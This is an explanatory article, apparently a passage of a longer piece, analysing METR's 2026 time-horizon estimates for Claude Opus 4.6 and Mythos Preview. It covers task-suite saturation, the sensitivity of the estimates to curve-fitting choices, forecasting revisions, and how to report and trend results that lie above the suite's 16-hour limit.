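The interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours, and METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 on the same suite extends to just over 12 hours, so the two overlap. This overlap is weak evidence that the models are equally strong, because much of the uncertainty in each estimate comes from the choice of tasks. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would lengthen both time horizons.

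If one model solves 15 of the 31 long tasks and another solves the same 15 plus five more, only those five matter for comparing them, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the models were equally strong, each of the five would be equally likely to be solved by either one, and the same model would solve all five only one time in 16. If they had instead attempted different sets of tasks, two equally strong models would differ by five or more tasks about one time in five.

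METR published such a comparison for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some tasks in TH1.1 are public, and Opus 4.5 had failed at least once on six of them.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: a research question ("which does worse") | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming-contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
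| RE-Bench: a small experiment on scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on five of the six tasks and equally badly on the other. The list exaggerates the general difference between the models because it leaves out every public task on which Opus 4.5 had no room to improve. The results are still good evidence that Opus 4.6 was stronger, at least on this kind of work.

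The size of the improvement in hours is much less certain. In the imaginary comparison, five extra successes would make the time horizon about three times as long if the slope were 0.6, but only 1.6 times as long if it were 1.4. In its January note on limitations, METR therefore described the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

### Signs that a suite is close to saturation

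Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and judged nearly half of them to be saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. To judge whether the top models are distinguishable, they compare the score gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error. They call a benchmark stagnant if its top models are indistinguishable but still score well below that maximum.

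TH1.1 does not fit this definition neatly. Opus 4.6 still failed about half of its attempts at tasks of around 12 hours, which on an ordinary benchmark would leave plenty of room to measure better models. But measuring a time horizon also requires tasks long enough that the model usually fails them, so a suite can stop giving useful estimates well before any model gets full marks. The warning signs are too few failures on the longest tasks, a time horizon close to the length of the longest task, an upper limit on the estimate that is longer than any task in the suite, and large changes in the estimate when a few tasks are removed.

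Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest tasks at least once. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. (METR's total of 31 also includes tasks of exactly eight hours and tasks in other subjects.) Opus 4.6 attempted each of the 19 six times. It solved four every time and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five.

The 12-hour estimate was also close to the end of the suite, about 1.3 doublings short of 30 hours. The January estimate for Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, had been 2.5 doublings short. Another jump as large as the one METR measured between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would have produced an estimate of 24 hours, and the suite had hardly any tasks longer than that.

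The upper limit of 66 hours was more than twice the length of the longest task. Opus 4.5's upper limit on TH1.1 had been about 12 hours, and METR could observe successes and failures on tasks of that length. An upper limit beyond 30 hours depends on assuming that the success rate keeps falling along the same logistic curve.

Finally, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the suite's public tasks. These are 34 of the 228 tasks: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Without them, most other models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

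Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Most of the model's gains over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, where the goal is to make something run faster or score higher. Opus 4.6 seems to be good at such work in general. METR suspected that the fall in the estimate mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. Both estimates lie well inside the 95% interval.

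In the two-point calculation above, one more or one fewer success among 31 long tasks would change the estimate from 12 hours to about 15 or 10, a narrower range than the eight to 20 hours in Becker's single-task example. METR's weighting of task families may explain part of the difference, because it gives extra weight to tasks unrelated to any others in the suite.

A large change in a time-horizon estimate is weak evidence of saturation by itself. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when METR moved to TH1.1, even though it was far below the length of the longest tasks in either suite. For Opus 4.6, the change coincided with few failures and an upper limit that METR had no tasks to test.

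### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On January 14, 2026, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it being below 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of it being above 40. Cotra started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours. Two doublings in a year would give 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent pace was faster than the long-run trend.

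By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The new estimate of 12 hours was still below the low end of the forecast, but ten months of the year remained. Even at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would become 24 hours by September.

Cotra also recalculated what different growth rates would have predicted in January for the end of the year. The original doubling time of 212 days gave 16 hours, the faster rate since 2024 (one doubling every 118 days) gave 43 hours, and the growth of 2025 alone (about one doubling every three and a half months) gave 54 hours. Cotra concluded that it would have been better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven years.

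Cotra based the revision more on the model having solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once than on the 12-hour figure. This is strong evidence that the model could sometimes complete tasks of this length, but weaker evidence of how reliably it could do so. Four tasks solved in all six runs and ten solved in one to five runs would give an average success rate of anywhere from 30% to 65%. The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too, because METR had timed people on only five of the 19.

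Evidence from outside the suite supported the same conclusion. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Cotra thought such projects would take people weeks or months. She also thought agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on very precisely specified software tasks. METR's tasks are less precisely specified, so these successes do not translate directly into a time horizon on its suite.

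Cotra now guessed that the time horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 hours in February would take about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, the same pace as in 2025. But the February estimate was uncertain. Starting from 5.3 hours, the time horizon would have to double every two and a half months, while starting from 66 hours, it would need less than one doubling.

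Cotra also questioned whether the time a task takes a person would still measure its difficulty at such lengths. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split among several people, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing the work of others.

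Tom Cunningham had therefore suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. The two times are similar for the tasks in METR's suite but could diverge for longer ones. Cotra wrote that the time horizon measured in one person's hours might then start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that dividing up the work would fully succeed, because people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and splitting a six-month project into fully independent pieces might itself take two months.

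These doubts also affected Cotra's forecast for the full automation of AI research, meaning that a company could dismiss all its human technical staff and slow its progress by only 25%. In January, Cotra had given this a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters called that a bit high, but the February results made 10% seem about right again. Cotra still considered full automation much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026, but no longer saw any solid trend that could rule out 2026.

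In April, critics asked why METR had not added more long tasks. A METR researcher replied that METR was working on them, and accepted that Opus 4.6's real time horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could accurately measure.

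## March 2026: how far the answer depends on the statistical analysis

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 also depended on how METR analyzed its data. On March 20, 2026, METR published *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* in its *Notes*, a series of rough research updates. The paper, by Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, applied different analyses to the same results. Most of the changes Barry tried shortened the time horizons of recent models, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 usually changed the most.

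### The penalty that flattened the curves

One change corrected a mistake. METR meant to find the time horizon h and the slope β that make a model's results as probable as possible. Until March 3, its software instead maximized

C × L − β²

Here L is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the actual results, and C was 10. Adding a penalty like β² is called regularization, and statisticians often use it to stop a fit from following noise. This penalty made every curve slightly too flat by pulling the slope towards zero, the value it would have if longer tasks were no harder than short ones. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

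Flattening a model's curve rotates it around a point somewhere in the middle of the data, because the curve still has to match the model's overall record. A strong model passes most tasks, so this point is at a shorter task length than its time horizon, and flattening the curve lengthens the horizon. If the predicted success rate of Opus 4.6 on one-hour tasks stays at 82%, lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.56 moves its time horizon from 12 hours to 14.3, close to METR's original estimate of 14.5. The effect is reversed for a weak model, which fails most tasks and so has a curve that rotates around a point longer than its time horizon. If its success rate on one-hour tasks stays at 16%, the same change of slope shortens its time horizon from 4 minutes to 3.3.

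Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 80% time horizons generally rose, with larger changes for earlier models. This probably explains why METR's 80% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 15 to 20 minutes while its 50% figure barely changed. The mistake had also made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it shortened the time horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones.

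### How a better record can give a shorter time horizon

Even without the penalty, the curves of strong models are quite flat, because these models occasionally fail very easy tasks. To see how much this matters, Barry counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

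This happens because the log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. If a curve gives a model a 50% chance on a task, either result lowers the log-likelihood by log 2, or about 0.7. If the curve gives it a 99.9% chance and the model fails, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9, as much as for ten results on tasks with a 50% chance. A time horizon of 12 hours is 4,320 times as long as a ten-second task, so a curve with a slope of 1 predicts one failure in about 4,300 attempts at such a task. A curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts one in about 150. A few careless mistakes are therefore enough to make the flatter curve fit better.

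METR's figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95 when the easy failures disappeared. The table shows what the two curves predict.

| Task length | Real record | Easy failures changed to successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross between five and six hours. For longer tasks, the second curve predicts fewer successes, although Opus 4.6's results on those tasks are the same in both records. A logistic curve has only one slope, so anything that flattens it at one-minute tasks also flattens it at 16-hour tasks and moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

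A model's failure on a one-minute task is weak evidence about the task length at which it succeeds half the time, though it matters to anyone who wants a reliable assistant. Most of the influential failures were probably not on the very shortest tasks, since leaving out SWAA, the set of tasks of up to 30 seconds, changed time horizons by less than 10%.

### Other curves

In its January note on the method's limitations, METR said that a more flexible curve would be better, particularly for the 80% time horizon. It had kept the logistic curve because it was easy to understand and because there were too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. The curve also had to be quick to fit, since reproducing METR's results takes around 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

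Barry tried a range of alternatives, without spending long on any of them.

| Method | How it differs from METR's |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All models share one slope, and only the time horizon varies |
| Reliability ceiling | Predicted success never exceeds 99.5%, however short the task |
| Beta-binomial | Adds to the ceiling an allowance for repeated attempts at a task having similar results |
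| Cauchy curve | Success approaches 100% much more slowly on short tasks |
| Weibull curve | Failure follows a formula from the study of survival times |
| Least squares | The fit minimizes squared errors, so a surprising failure costs much less |
| Splines and local averages | The data determine the curve's shape, with no single formula |

For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and 2 for the 80% time horizon. Across recent models, these methods lowered the 50% estimate by up to 35% and raised the 80% estimate by up to 100%.

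The Weibull curve comes from an earlier analysis by Hamilton (2026), who applied survival analysis to METR's data. In medicine, this method estimates how long patients live. Here, the "death" is a mistake that ruins the attempt, and the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, every hour of a task carries the same risk of failure. A model with a 50% success rate at 12 hours would then have a 25% success rate at 24. If κ is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Toby Ord had earlier suggested constant risk as the natural starting assumption, but he took Hamilton's results as evidence that the risk declines. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5. The model's success rate at 24 hours would then be 38%, compared with 40% on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. The two formulas therefore give it nearly the same time horizon, about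 11 and 12 hours.

Barry compared the methods by testing how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to. For each model, Barry left out one family of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the model's success on the missing family. Leaving out a single task would have been too easy a test, because the model's result could be predicted from its results on the other tasks in the family. The fixed slope made the best predictions on both measures of error. The Weibull curve, one of the local averages and most of the logistic versions were nearly as accurate.

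METR's figures imply that the shared slope was about 0.84, steeper than Opus 4.6's own slope of 0.6, and that using it reduced the model's time horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR had already used a fixed slope in its 2025 study of other kinds of work, for benchmarks whose only published result was an overall score. That slope was the average from METR's original tasks, equivalent to about 0.87 in the formula used here.

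A shared slope predicts well because a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Barry first pulled each slope towards the average instead of towards zero, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that a shared slope predicts better on 11 of 12 measures.

This is a good reason to take 8 hours 20 minutes at least as seriously as 12 hours. But the test covers all the models and all the task lengths, so it mostly measures prediction accuracy on tasks well short of Opus 4.6's time horizon. If the newest models have flatter curves than older ones, using a shared slope would make their estimated time horizons too short. METR had too few long tasks to tell whether the flatness was real.

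### Leaving out the public tasks

Developers could train their models on METR's public tasks, although METR asks them not to, so an analyst could reasonably use only the private ones. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it removes the five RE-Bench tasks.

A rough calculation shows how five tasks can have such a large effect. Suppose Opus 4.6 succeeded in half of its attempts at the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, including nearly all of its attempts at the five RE-Bench tasks. Its success rate on the other 26 would then be about 41%. In the simplified fit in the previous section, a fall of nine percentage points cut the time horizon from 12 hours to 7.8. METR's weighting probably adds to the effect, because each RE-Bench task appears to be a family of its own.

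For most other models, the 80% time horizon changed more than the 50% figure when Barry left out the public tasks, and for many recent models the 80% figure fell. This makes it harder to treat the 80% figure as a safe substitute when the 50% figure becomes unreliable.

### Errors in the task lengths

All these methods treat each task's length as known exactly. Barry was least certain about this assumption and tried to measure how wrong it is.

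For tasks that several people had completed, Barry compared their times. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which Barry estimated as the geometric mean of the times. Averaging reduces the error, so if four people complete a task, their geometric mean should be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length 80% of the time. To check METR's estimates for tasks without human times, Barry used tasks that METR had first estimated and people had later completed. 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four. Estimates for the longest tasks, most of which had no human times, could be worse, because METR can check an estimate this way only if somebody finishes the task.

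For the longest tasks, errors of this kind are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Suppose METR lists a task at 24 hours and is wrong by a factor of three. The task could take eight hours or 72. METR had many more tasks of around eight hours than of around 72, so an overestimate is much more likely. The same bias appears whenever someone picks the most extreme values from noisy data, such as the best players after one week of a season. When a model completes an eight-hour task that METR lists at 24 hours, the fit treats it as a success on a 24-hour task, which raises the estimated time horizon.

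The errors also flatten the curve. If a task listed at 30 minutes really takes five hours, models will fail it more often than they would fail a true 30-minute task. Such failures affect the 80% time horizon especially strongly, so the errors tend to make it too low for all models.

Barry's simpler remedy was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% time horizons. Some reduction was inevitable because the cap shortens tasks. Some models still had time horizons above eight hours, so Barry concluded that the high figures were not due to a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated. But the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task that METR lists at six, and it shortens several tasks that probably do take more than eight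 hours.

The other remedy was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the task lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors of about the size of the measured errors, made 200 such data sets for each amount of added noise, and calculated the time horizon from each one. Barry then fitted the formula

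H(λ) = H(0) × e^(bλ)

where H is the time horizon and λ is the amount of added noise. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise already in the data. The data with no noise at all would be at λ = −1, which Barry could reach only by extending the fitted curve backwards.

For Opus 4.6, the fit implies that adding as much noise as the data already contained lengthens the time horizon by about 57% on average. Dividing 12 hours by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The table compares four of the curves before and after this correction. The uncorrected figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes METR published.

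| Curve for Opus 4.6 | Before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, fixed slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

Before the correction, the longest estimate is about 1.4 times the shortest. After it, the ratio is 1.15, mostly because the fixed-slope estimate barely changes. The noise lengthens Opus 4.6's time horizon largely by flattening its curve. A shared slope limits the flattening because it also depends on the results of many weaker models.

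The agreement is encouraging, but all four corrections depend on the same noise estimate and the same extrapolation. Barry warned readers not to attach too much weight to these figures. In the simulations that added about as much noise as the data already had, the effect on Opus 4.6 ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%, so reversing it would reduce the estimate by anywhere from zero to 60%. With one of the local averages, the correction failed because adding noise sometimes produced a curve that never crossed 50%.

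Other corrections could raise the time horizon. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it sets task lengths, and Barry did not test the effect of including them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later found that accounting for them lengthened time horizons by 28–47%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Why older models barely move

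The same changes had much less effect on models with time horizons far from the longest tasks.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy failures changed to successes | −25% | No other large reductions |
| Private tasks only | −40% | Generally within 5–10% |
| SIMEX correction | −36% | Little effect on models before Opus 4.5 |

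For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, METR has plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point, so any curve that fits the results has to cross 50% at roughly the same length. If an analyst makes the curve flatter, it pivots around a point close to 50%, and the time horizon hardly changes. Errors in task lengths also matter less, because some of them cancel out across tasks of similar length on both sides. This may be why METR found, in an earlier check on models still far from the end of the suite, that adding random errors to the human times made little difference.

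This suggests that an evaluator can test for saturation without building new tasks or running the model again, by fitting several reasonable curves to the existing results. If the curves give similar time horizons for older models but very different ones for the newest, the suite probably has too few tasks near the newest model's 50% point. The test can miss other problems, though. Several curves fitted to the old tasks could have given similar time horizons for GPT-5 without showing how much its time horizon would rise when METR changed its tasks in January.

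Barry concluded that the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than any of these analytical choices. With so few tasks at any length, the subjects they happened to cover could strongly affect the result. Barry also stressed that the time a task takes people is a very imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model.

For Opus 4.6, the individual changes gave time horizons of roughly 7 to 12 hours, well within METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry got figures slightly below 5.3 hours only by combining the private tasks with the SIMEX correction, and only for two of the four curves.

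## May 2026: the 16-hour limit and the reporting of lower bounds

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR had tested the model during a limited period in March. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

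METR's public data contain a more exact figure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will use AI to build software they now buy, gives the raw estimate as 17.4 hours and the 80% time horizon as 3.1 hours.

METR set the limit because only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. With five tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of that rate is about 22 percentage points. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but considered measurements in this range too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

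The shortage of tasks explains why estimates deteriorate around 16 hours, but not why the limit is 16 rather than 12 or 20. The uncertainty does not jump at that point. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was below the limit, yet the top of its interval was about 12 times the bottom. The ratio for Mythos Preview was 6.5, probably because its curve was steeper. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.8 for Mythos Preview, compared with 0.6 for Opus 4.6. Both intervals still extend far beyond the longest task.

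METR's page also listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, without time horizons. METR explained that its capacity is limited and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. The missing figures therefore do not show that these models were above the limit.

### Ways to report a model above the limit

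An evaluator who cannot locate a model's time horizon still has several ways to report what the tests found.

| Way of reporting | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with a warning | Mythos Preview: 17.4 hours, unreliable | People may copy the number without the warning |
| "At least" the limit | Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours | Easy to mistake for a confidence limit |
| One-sided confidence limit | Mythos Preview: above about 9.5 hours | Leaves out how much stronger the model may be |
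| 80% time horizon | Mythos Preview: 3.1 hours | Sensitive to mistakes on short tasks |
| Success by length band | Opus 4.6: 94% on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours | Very few tasks in the longest band |
| No figure | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 | Strong models may be missing from the record |

METR used "at least 16 hours" to mean that its best estimate was above 16 hours and that it did not trust the exact value. The phrase does not rule out a shorter time horizon, since METR's 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so 8.5 hours is a lower limit at the 97.5% level. If the lower half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lower limit at the 95% level is about 9.5 hours, and about 59% of METR's resampled estimates would exceed 16 hours.

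The 80% time horizon avoids the shortage of long tasks. Before METR published its result, a statistical consultant who had worked with METR noted that this figure should still be measurable. The consultant's paper, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, used Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, to predict a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. The first was longer than any task METR had, but the second was well within the suite's range. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, although it tested an early version of the model.

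By this measure, Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6. Its 80% time horizon was about 2.7 times as long, while its 50% time horizon was only about 1.45 times as long. But Barry's test on Opus 4.6 showed that fewer careless mistakes on easy tasks would also raise the 80% figure relative to the 50% one.

The 80% time horizon also depends on whether the 80% success rate is for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that estimates each task's difficulty separately, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at about 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second. The second figure is lower because the hardest tasks of any length pull the average success rate down. The author considered the second definition the useful one and concluded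 that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high.

METR staff agreed about the definition but disputed the size of the error. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy, so its figures should already be close to those the second definition would give. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis exaggerated differences in task difficulty by including tasks whose human times were only estimates. The disagreement is large enough that any report of an 80% time horizon needs to describe the method, even when the suite has plenty of tasks of the right length.

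*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, used success rates by length band, which need no fitted curve, to show how little most of the suite contributed to the estimate for Opus 4.6. The model succeeded on 94% of tasks of around half an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes adds almost no information about its limits. The critics also objected that METR's chart cut off the top of the model's confidence interval. A METR employee replied that differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals, and that METR probably needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

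METR's page already plots the success rate on every task next to the fitted curve. For a model above the 16-hour limit, the most informative short report would give its success rates on the longest tasks and a confidence limit. The uncertain estimate would stay in the data file for people who want to reanalyze it.

### Working out a lower bound by hand

Suppose a model attempts five unrelated tasks of 16 hours or longer, once each, and completes all five. If its true success rate on such tasks were 50% or lower, the probability of this result would be at most 0.5^5, or about 3%. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore conclude that the success rate is above 50%. Four successes in four attempts would not be enough, because 0.5^4 is about 6%.

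A single failure weakens the conclusion a lot. A model with a 50% success rate would complete at least four of the five tasks 19% of the time. To find what four successes in five do support, the evaluator looks for the success rate p at which a result at least this good has a 5% probability:

5p^4(1 − p) + p^5 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.34, so although the model completed 80% of the tasks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 34%. To show a rate above 50% despite some failures, the evaluator would need more tasks.

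| Failures | Tasks needed to show a success rate above 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

TH1.1 has exactly five tasks of 16 hours or more. Without the fitted curve, which also uses results from shorter tasks, a model would have to complete all five to confirm a 16-hour time horizon. A model with a true success rate of 80% on such tasks would do so only a third of the time, so even a model with a time horizon well above 16 hours would usually fall short.

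*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, inferred from even fewer tasks that the model's time horizon was probably longer than 40 hours. Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. A model with a 50% success rate would complete at least two of three tasks half the time, and the 95% lower limit on the success rate is only 14%. However, "probably" is a weaker claim than 95% confidence. If every success rate is considered equally plausible beforehand, two successes in three give a 69% chance that the rate is above 50%. The result gives some reason to suspect a time horizon above 40 hours, but it is far from enough to establish one.

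These calculations assume that the tasks are unrelated. If the five tasks belonged to two families, and the model always succeeded or failed on a whole family, completing all five would be no stronger evidence of ability than completing two unrelated tasks. A model with a 50% success rate would complete all five a quarter of the time.

Repeated runs create a similar problem. METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 attempts at the five longest tasks. If the attempts were independent, 20 successes would be enough to show a success rate above 50%. But the model might have succeeded every time on three tasks, twice on the fourth and never on the fifth. This is closer to three successes in five tasks, which a model with a 50% success rate would match or beat half the time.

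A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With six runs and a correlation of 0.6, the divisor is 4, and the 30 attempts are worth only 7.5 independent ones. The correlation in METR's data is probably high, since METR found that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. More runs would show more precisely how reliably the model completes these five tasks, but not whether other 16-hour tasks are equally easy for it.

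### What the limit does to the trend

Malo and colleagues fitted a trend line to METR's leading models since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. They left out models with time horizons above 16 hours and describe this exclusion as METR's own rule for fitting the line. METR's notice does not mention the rule, but it does call those measurements unreliable, and the rule follows naturally from that.

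Excluding Mythos Preview under the rule made little difference to this fit. The fitted line doubles every 129 days and reaches 40 hours around December 2026, so it is at roughly 10 hours in April, when Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was above the line at 17.4 hours, so including it would have shortened the doubling time slightly.

The effect could become much larger as more models approach the limit. Leaving out the highest points on a straight line would not change its slope if there were no measurement error, but with error, the rule removes overestimates near the limit and keeps underestimates. In this made-up example, the true time horizon doubles every four months. Two equally strong models appear on each date, and the evaluator estimates half the true value for one and twice the true value for the other.

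| Release date | True time horizon | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Month 4 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Month 8 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Month 12 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |

A line fitted to all eight estimates gives the correct doubling time of four months, because the errors cancel on each date. If the evaluator drops the 32-hour estimate for being above 16 hours, the 8-hour estimate from the same month remains and pulls down the end of the line. The doubling time becomes 5.2 months, and progress seems to have slowed. Recording the 32-hour estimate as 16 hours instead reduces the error but doesn't remove it, giving 4.7 months.

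Statisticians have a better method for such data, which they call right-censored, meaning that the exact value is unknown but lies above some limit. The problem is common in forecasts of when something will happen, because many forecasting systems look only a fixed time ahead. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains that such a system can still give a usable forecast of the median, but not of the mean if the event lies beyond the limit in any of its simulations. The same is true of time horizons. The median of 4, 8, 12 and "more than 16" hours is 10 hours, whatever the last value is, but the mean is unknown.

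To fit a trend to censored data, an analyst assumes that the logarithms of the estimates scatter around a straight line, a + bt, with standard deviation σ. For an estimate below the limit, the fit uses how probable that exact value would be. For one above the limit, it uses the probability of getting any value higher than the limit:

1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/σ)

Here t is the model's release date, c is the logarithm of 16 hours, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, which gives the probability of a value below a given point. If σ corresponds to a factor of two, a line that passes through 32 hours on the release date gives this result a probability of 84%, and a line through 8 hours gives it 16%. The fit therefore penalizes lines that pass well below 16 hours, but it doesn't require the exact value of an estimate above 16 hours. In the example, this method gives a doubling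 time of about 4.1 months, close to the true value.

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is above 16 hours, but the true time horizon may be shorter. The method handles this correctly because σ allows for measurement error. Requiring the line to stay above 16 hours on that date would make progress look too fast.

An analyst can also avoid the problem by fitting the trend directly to the task results, without first estimating a time horizon for each model. The ability of a model that completes nearly every task is then poorly determined, and that model has little effect on the trend's slope. The reanalysis that cast doubt on METR's 80% figures used this approach, with data on models up to GPT-5.2.

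### Steady or accelerating growth

The same reanalysis compared four possible trends in the models' ability: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic curve, which accelerates; a power law, which can accelerate or slow down; and an S-shaped curve, which levels off. The straight line gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months. All four fitted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

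| Growth in ability | Time horizon reaches one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reached one month. A METR employee suggested that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of these shapes and leave steady growth or slight acceleration as the best fits. The author repeated the analysis with all the models METR had measured on either suite, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

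Steady and accelerating growth look similar over a short period and differ most clearly at the end of the data. The newest models therefore provide the best evidence of acceleration, but METR measures them least precisely. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four and a half months later. If the true figure for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, the time horizon was doubling about every 6.7 months, close to the original long-run rate. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was about six weeks.

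This range is somewhat too wide because both models attempted the same tasks, but it also ignores the uncertainty about Opus 4.5. Anyone who took "at least 16 hours" as a true minimum would calculate a doubling time of at most 2.8 months and conclude that progress had clearly accelerated, which METR's interval does not support. Replacing the estimate with a censored value removes a source of bias, but it doesn't show whether the true figure was 20 or 50 hours, and testing for acceleration depends on that difference.

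### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

A lower bound can show that a model has a capability. If a model reliably completes 16-hour tasks without cheating or having seen the answers, it can do tasks of that length, whether or not it can also do 50-hour ones. Ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound below the level thought to be dangerous.

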